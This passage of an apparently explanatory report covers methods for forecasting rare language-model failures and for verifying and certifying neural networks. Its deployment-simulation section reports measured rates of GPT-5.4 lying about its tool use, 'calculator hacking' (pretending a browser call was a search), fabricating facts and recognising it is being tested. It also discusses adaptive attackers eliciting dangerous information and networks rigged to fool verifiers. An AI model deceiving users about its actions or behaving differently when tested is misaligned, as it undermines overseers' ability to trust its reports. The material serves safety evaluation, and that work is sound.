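A less sensitive check gives a weaker bound on how common a failure could be. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT responses produced after OpenAI released GPT-5.4. They assumed their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. They found none, which at 95% confidence rules out new kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000 responses. If the search could catch even a single occurrence and they had allowed for only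 one new kind, the bound would have been about 0.4 in 100,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A single trial cannot distinguish a model that never complies with a harmful request from one that complies once in 1,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

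If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, a single run of the model gives its probability, because the model computes a probability for every token. Otherwise the tester samples many answers to each query and counts. The next step is to convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. The tester takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line,

ln S = aψ + b,

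where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The worst of n queries should lie roughly where S equals 1/n, so the tester solves for ψ at that point and converts it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose tail is straight on this scale, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor.

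For example, suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a typical thousand has one in 10,000. The value of −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

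Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast both this total risk and the risk from the worst single query.

They tested the method on four Claude models from 2024 and 19 requests for dangerous information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each request. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases.

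The average error was much worse, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the 72% and the 1.7 come from the same forecasts, those that missed by more than tenfold were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method would then usually give a good forecast but occasionally a terrible one. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

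Most of these forecasts were for one exact sentence, which is far less likely than a harmful answer in any wording. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or about 1.5-fold. The researchers also tested forecasts for ordinary use, writing 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an assistant and asking it multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power. When no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

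These experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would extend the line a millionfold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Extreme-value forecasting needs queries that sometimes produce the behaviour. If a model always outputs its highest-scoring token, each input either always produces the behaviour or never does, and a tester may never see it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token at random from a fixed distribution, such as one over tokens common in Python code, and estimated how often the model would predict a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They gave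 each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked the estimates against 4.3 billion runs.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that produces the rare output more often, then corrects for the change. If P(x) is the original probability of an input x and Q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each input that produces the output counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. Suppose the output occurs when, and only when, a certain token comes first, which happens once in a million inputs. A tester who puts that token first half the time will see the output in half the runs, and each one counts as 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Averaging over all the runs gives the correct rate of one in a million.

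Wu and Hilton used gradients to find tokens that made the output more likely. But importance sampling still requires finding inputs that produce the output, and sometimes nobody can. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that gives a chosen result is infeasible, but the result's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

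Another approach models the network's internal activations. It runs random inputs through the network, records the activations just before the output, and splits each set of activations into the part along a direction that favours the target token and the remainder. Pairing every first part with every remainder turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the target token is the share of these artificial samples that would produce it. This assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

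Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester with a new model would not have. They did this partly because their measure of error is undefined when an estimate is zero.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) dropped this adjustment. Their measure of error accepts estimates of zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while pairing activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

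They also proposed a method that estimates the chance of a rare output in stages. A one-in-a-million chance is equivalent to six successive one-in-ten chances. At each stage, such a method could keep the tenth of the activations closest to producing the target, make varied copies of them and repeat. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat pairing on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, pairing could do better because it tended to overestimate. The better method might therefore depend on whether a developer is trying to rule out a catastrophe or avoid false alarms.

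All these results concern single tokens and artificial inputs. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or many actions in a row, and no one has shown that the methods work for those.

### Calculating the answer from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, has since tried to replace sampling altogether. In 2025 its researchers conjectured that calculation from a network's weights can always match or beat sampling, if one also knows how training produced those weights.

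A single ReLU neuron shows why this might work. Suppose its two inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve and its weights are 3 and 4. Their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Estimating that average to within 1% by sampling would typically take about 21,000 random inputs.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated with each other. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handle these layers by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm updates the cumulants at each layer, and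 the last set gives the network's average output. For a network with n neurons per layer, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling.

In experiments on networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on other steps.

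Wu and colleagues also estimated how often a neuron near the end of the network would exceed a threshold. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, they estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error under 30%. With the same computation, sampling would return an estimate of zero about 99% of the time.

These networks were untrained and had random weights. Training creates patterns in the weights that the algorithm does not account for, and unlike the random inputs, real users' messages do not follow a known formula. Wu and colleagues suggest treating a trained network's weights as part structure and part randomness, but leave the details to future work. The method therefore cannot yet forecast the failures of a language model in use.

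### Forecasts checked after release

Before releasing a new chatbot, a developer can try it on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer from each and had the new model write another. An AI grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers, and later in real use. The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

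| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Signs of believing it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 20 behaviours, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and 15 forecasts were within a factor of two. The other five were all too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. The worst forecast was 21 times too low. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had run a search.

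A baseline that assumed GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the simulation. Its median error was again about 1.5-fold, and its worst was about fivefold. The simulation did not beat this baseline on the statistical test that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It was more useful when behaviour changed. The simulation was closer than the baseline to the true rate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. Over three releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

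The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released in March 2026, then revised them in April after improving the simulation. The revised forecasts came after the release but were still blind, because nobody on the team had looked at the measured rates. The same grader produced both the forecast and measured rates, so comparing them would not reveal any misbehaviour the grader consistently missed.

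To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Simulation also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or not, it labeled about 5% of both the real and the simulated conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of those from each group of traditional tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as a new part of the company's safety review, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) still lists it in December.

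### When use differs from the tests

A change in who uses a model, or what they use it for, can invalidate a forecast. Williams and colleagues tested one such change by replacing recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. This is a fairly small increase for conversations that old, but both collections consist of ordinary chat. Agents that edit files and send messages are harder to simulate because the results of their actions depend on the state of other systems. In tests on OpenAI's internal coding sessions, another model simulated those systems. When that model had access to the original code and past tool results, among other aids, a judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones.

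Attackers are harder to forecast because they learn from their failures. Extreme-value forecasting treats queries as independent draws, and Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who did not adapt. In the earlier example, the worst of 1,000 queries succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, and the fitted line would give the worst of a million a success rate of about 6.5%. An attacker who started from the worst of the 1,000 and raised its success rate tenfold three times would reach 10% after far fewer attempts.

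The tail may also have a different shape from the one fitted. Suppose that one query in a million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the phrase, so the ten highest scores won't reflect it. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, as importance sampling does, but testers would need some idea of which conversations are risky.

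## Can one prove that a trained network will not fail?

Even a large test leaves most inputs untried. A verifier is a program that analyzes the network's arithmetic, and it can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Given a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, it tries to prove that every input in the set gives an output with that property, or to find one that doesn't, called a counterexample.

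For an image classifier, the set of inputs might be every picture within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 from a photograph of a cat, and the property to prove might be that "cat" keeps the highest score. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Many useful verifiers are incomplete and sometimes return "unknown".

For the four-pixel classifier, dividing the margin by six was enough for a proof because the score was linear, but a proof is harder for a network with ReLU neurons.

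### A proof by hand

Take a network with one input x and two ReLU neurons, whose output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we want to prove that y stays below 1.5. The output y is the absolute value of x, so the property is true, but a verifier has to derive this from the weights.

Interval bounds are the simplest method. Each neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to output 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

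Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and the proof succeeds.

A verifier can also split the problem at x = 0. The network is linear on each half, with y = x on the right and y = −x on the left, so the bounds are now exact, and y ranges from 0 to 1.

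Linear relaxation can prove some properties only after the input range is split. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5 on the same range, but the best linear relaxation gives an upper bound of only 0.75, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.6. After a split at x = 0, both neurons output zero on the left half. On the right half, the first neuron outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so the difference is at most 0.5.

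### Bounds first, then splits

Most leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound. In bound propagation, the verifier uses the range of the inputs to bound the neurons in the first layer, uses those bounds to bound the second layer, and continues to the output. If the final bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into parts and bounds each separately.

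The verifier can split the problem by halving the range of an input or by treating a ReLU neuron's two phases (passing its input on or outputting zero) as separate cases. It drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the rest until nothing remains or it finds a counterexample. Splitting on neurons must eventually end, because the network is linear once every neuron's phase is fixed.

Much of the progress has come from tighter bounds. When a neuron's phase is uncertain, any line a·z with a slope a between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on ReLU(z). The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradients to tighten its bounds, much as training uses them to adjust weights, and processes many parts of the problem at once on a graphics processor.

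### Why the worst case is slow

A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. For 300 neurons that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely to exist.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether one can set a list of true-or-false variables so that every clause in another list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

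1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

For each clause, the result is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results, and the total equals the number of clauses only if the inputs solve the puzzle. The network must also rule out inputs between 0 and 1, but the version of this step in *Reluplex* fails to exclude some of them. One easy fix is to require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which happens only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

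A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. No known algorithm can do this, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The theorem does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. The field's annual contest included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

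Verifiers can often avoid most of the splits. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a general-purpose solver may try every combination of phases, whereas Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, delays each split as long as possible. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as an early form of branch and bound. Katz and colleagues found that in networks with 300 neurons, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough for the bounds to fix the phases of all the others.

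### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Those networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had chosen its advice from a table of more than two gigabytes. Its developers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the position, heading and speed of the two aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict". Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice between the tested points.

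Because the networks have only five inputs, one can state properties that cover whole regions of the sky. Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. While checking another property, it found a case where a network's advice differed from the table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

Proving one property took Reluplex more than four and a half days of computing for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on another four. Proofs also took longer for larger sets of inputs. Reluplex needed 6 seconds to prove that small changes to one input would not alter the advice within a radius of 0.01, but about four hours for a radius of 0.1.

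ACAS Xu has since become a standard benchmark with 186 checks. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per check. Faster computers explain part of this improvement, and better methods explain the rest, since the theorem about the worst case has not changed.

### The 2026 competition

Thirteen verifiers took part in VNN-COMP in July 2026. The organisers ran them on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task, or instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and scored nothing if it gave no answer. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best verifier on each benchmark received 100.

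The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Besides ACAS Xu, they included image classifiers, a malware detector, controllers for flying robots and networks that predict how to run a power grid. The table shows the results for the top four verifiers and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier.

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total solved | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
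| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 | 665.3 |

α,β-CROWN also won the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it came within 3% of the winner's score. Its lack of wrong answers matters as much as its speed, since a bug in a verifier can produce a false proof.

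SuperSimple attacks the network and then tries bound propagation, but never splits the problem into smaller ones. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Running without a graphics processor explains some of the difference, but the results suggest that ordinary attacks find most of the failures in these benchmarks and that splitting matters mainly for proofs.

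α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, but this does not mean that it could verify 94% of the networks in use. The people who propose benchmarks choose problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, and its own team proposed seven of the 24. The teams also tune most verifiers to the benchmarks.

Size alone does not decide whether a proof is possible. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allowed changes to only one pixel, and others allowed small changes to the whole image.

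Much smaller networks can be harder to check. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make proofs easier, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds. The unfinished checks alone used about 35 days of computing.

Unfinished checks also make it hard to compare networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the answer. At a radius of 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% of the checks unfinished. A wider version had 60.3%, with 14.3% unfinished. If all the unfinished checks had succeeded, the figures would have been 72.6% and 74.6%, so it is not yet clear which network is more robust.

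### When a proof is wrong

The table probably undercounts wrong answers. For most instances, the organisers do not know the correct answer in advance. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the counterexample through the network to check which is right. A false proof goes unnoticed if no other verifier finds a counterexample.

One benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its own there. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) instead constructs networks that are known to be robust, so a verifier that reports a counterexample must be mistaken. A wrong answer can also be an invalid counterexample rather than a false proof. Agate had the most wrong answers of any entrant, 955, largely because a late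 bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted.

Even a bug-free verifier can prove something that does not hold for the deployed network. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Verifiers usually model a network with exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of its operations depends on the hardware and may vary from run to run.

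Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this difference to build networks that behave well under exact arithmetic but switch to wrong answers in a particular computing environment. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. In a network that nobody has tampered with, rounding should usually matter only when the margin is close to zero. But someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a firm limit on the rounding error, as a possible solution.

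Rounding also makes the competition harder to judge. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that only nearly violated a property, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed version of the software and required its input to lie exactly within the allowed set. They did not penalise a counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by up to 0.0001, but it could no longer overturn another verifier's proof. They eventually want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

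### Stating what the network should do

A verifier can only prove what someone has written as a formula, and the formula may not express what people want. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked. The developers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

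Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a cat", so researchers take pictures that people have labelled and prove that small changes to them don't change the network's answer. These proofs don't cover a cat in an unfamiliar pose. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness around every possible input, which requires comparing two copies of the network, but they succeeded only on small networks.

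The problem is clearer in networks that process language. One benchmark in the competition uses small classifiers that read sentences, for example to detect when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a separate language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. Treating each list as a point, they drew the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The verifier must show that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box.

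α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that corresponds to it. Conversely, a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also leaves out the language model that produced the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier with its roughly 4,000 weights.

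Proving something about a whole system takes more than a proof about its network. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide the work into proofs about the environment, the network and the connection between them. To show that two aircraft will not collide, for instance, one would have to prove that the network gives the right advice, that the sensor readings reach it in the right form, and that aircraft following the advice stay apart. General theorem provers can handle the physics but are hard to use on the network. Daggitt (2026) warns that a prover may crash when someone merely writes a network down in it.

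Dedicated verifiers use a language called VNN-LIB for stating properties. Until a new version in 2026, it could not express a property that compares two runs of the same network, such as "if only the load increases, the prediction must not fall". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) observes that training methods have no such formal language, so engineers can end up training a network for one version of a property and verifying another.

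A proof normally applies to a single set of weights, so engineers have to verify the network again if they round the weights or fine-tune it. One verifier, NNV, can also handle limited changes to the weights.

### Proofs about transformers

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) write in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". Attention is the main obstacle, because the products it computes are hard to bound with flat surfaces.

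Suppose that q and k each lie between −1 and 1. Two valid upper limits on their product are

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ −q + k + 1.

If q is 1 and k is −1, their product is −1. The first limit gives 3 and the second gives −1. If the signs are swapped, the product is still −1, but the first limit gives −1 and the second gives 3. An earlier method always used the same limit. Taking the smaller of the two is better, but the result is not a single flat surface, so the number of cases would multiply from layer to layer.

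Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by expressing the combined limit with a ReLU. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), and verifiers already have good methods for relaxing ReLUs. On 1,400 tasks with ten small models that classify text as positive or negative, the new bounds were more precise for most tasks, though slower to compute.

The other difficulty is softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. A verifier may have a range for each score and need the largest possible weighted average of the tokens' values. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves that the largest average occurs when every score is at one end of its range. With 100 tokens, that leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but only about 100 need checking. Tokens with large values should have their highest possible scores and the rest their lowest, so the verifier can sort the tokens by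 value and try each place to divide them. No method that uses only the ranges of the scores can give a tighter bound. The method certified more inputs on small attention networks that classify images.

The competition shows the current limits of such proofs. Its two vision transformers have only about 70,000 weights each, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. At a radius of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the designers had removed the pictures for which they could find an adversarial example, so a false proof would be hard to detect on this benchmark. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and came tenth overall, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score here.

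*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether a much larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would keep the same most likely next token when the numbers representing the prompt changed slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 examples. However, its bounds were sometimes wrong, and the researchers had to double a safety margin before the errors disappeared from their tests. The results are therefore estimates checked by sampling, not strict proofs. The radius is also probably far too small to cover replacing one word with another.

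## Can networks be built with guaranteed robustness?

Engineers can make a network's robustness much easier to prove by planning for the proof before training. They can limit how sharply the network's output changes with its input, take a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of each input, or train it so that a verifier can prove its robustness. All these methods reduce clean accuracy somewhat, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy.

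### Networks with a limited slope

Suppose that a network separates two classes by the sign of a single score f(x), and that its Lipschitz constant is at most K. A perturbation of length ε can change the score by at most Kε, so it cannot change the sign while Kε is less than |f(x)|. The certified radius is therefore

|f(x)|/K.

With more classes, a perturbation can lower the winning score and raise the runner-up at the same time. The whole list of scores moves a distance of at most Kε. The gap between two scores closes fastest when one falls by Kε/√2 and the other rises by the same amount, which closes it by √2·Kε. The answer is therefore safe within a radius of

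margin/(√2·K).

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the radius is about 0.35. Computing it takes one run of the network and doesn't require the correct label, so the network can give a radius with every answer. But as Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a network that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog will make the same mistake for any change to the image smaller than the radius.

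Multiplying all the scores by ten does not make the network more robust, because the margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow tenfold. Training has to widen the margin while keeping the constant limited. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiST* that a tighter limit favours robustness over accuracy, because the network cannot switch sharply between answers where two classes lie close together.

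The formula requires a value for K, but the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large to be useful. Engineers can fix this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each matrix then has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is 1 for any number of layers, whether or not the directions line up from layer to layer. Layers that shrank some directions could also keep the product from exceeding 1, but the scores would then change too little with the input to build wide margins. For the same reason, designers often replace ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, with functions such as the absolute value.

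### LipNeXt

An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, and correcting this at every step is expensive. Most earlier networks of this type therefore had no more than 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reached two billion by multiplying each matrix by a small rotation instead of adding a correction to it. The rotation is an infinite series,

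exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

but because the steps are small, two to four terms beyond I are usually enough. Small errors still build up, so the training program restores exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

Hu and colleagues also dropped convolutions. They proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves length only if it shifts the image, with or without reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

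The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified accuracy, in percent, at three L2 radii.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million weights | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
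| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, extra data | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights, extra data | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

BRONet has 68 million weights, so it is fair to compare it with the smallest LipNeXt, which does modestly better at every radius. Without extra data, making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images solved the problem. Extra data helped BRONet almost as much.

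On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. At a radius of 36/255, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. BRONet, with 86 million weights, had 49.3% clean and 37.6% certified accuracy, or 52.3% and 40.7% with generated images, which LipNeXt did not use. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt had 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet. Size still seems to help. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, although doubling the number of layers from 64 to 128 made no difference.

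These guarantees also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the certifier for an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, the certifier certified 98.42% of the MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. A common way of estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low and a certified radius that is too large. LipNeXt avoids that estimate, but it trains with 16-bit numbers, so rounding limits how exact its Lipschitz constant is.

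### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer, so each copy counts as one vote. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Earlier work had proved guarantees for this procedure, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) found the largest radius around the picture within which the votes alone can guarantee that the answer stays the same.

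Suppose that a noisy copy gets the winning class with probability p. An attacker who shifts the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The shift takes away the most votes if the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to δ. In that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve, so a boundary that leaves a share p of the copies on the winning side lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the picture. After the shift, the winning class keeps a share

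Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes. It keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, when p = 0.99, and about 0.64 when p = 0.9. The proof does not depend on the details of the network. Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is also a way of limiting slope, because after the vote Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original network was.

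Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from a sample of votes. If all n copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, the largest that can be certified with that many votes. The maximum is 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 4.3σ for a million. A much larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise.

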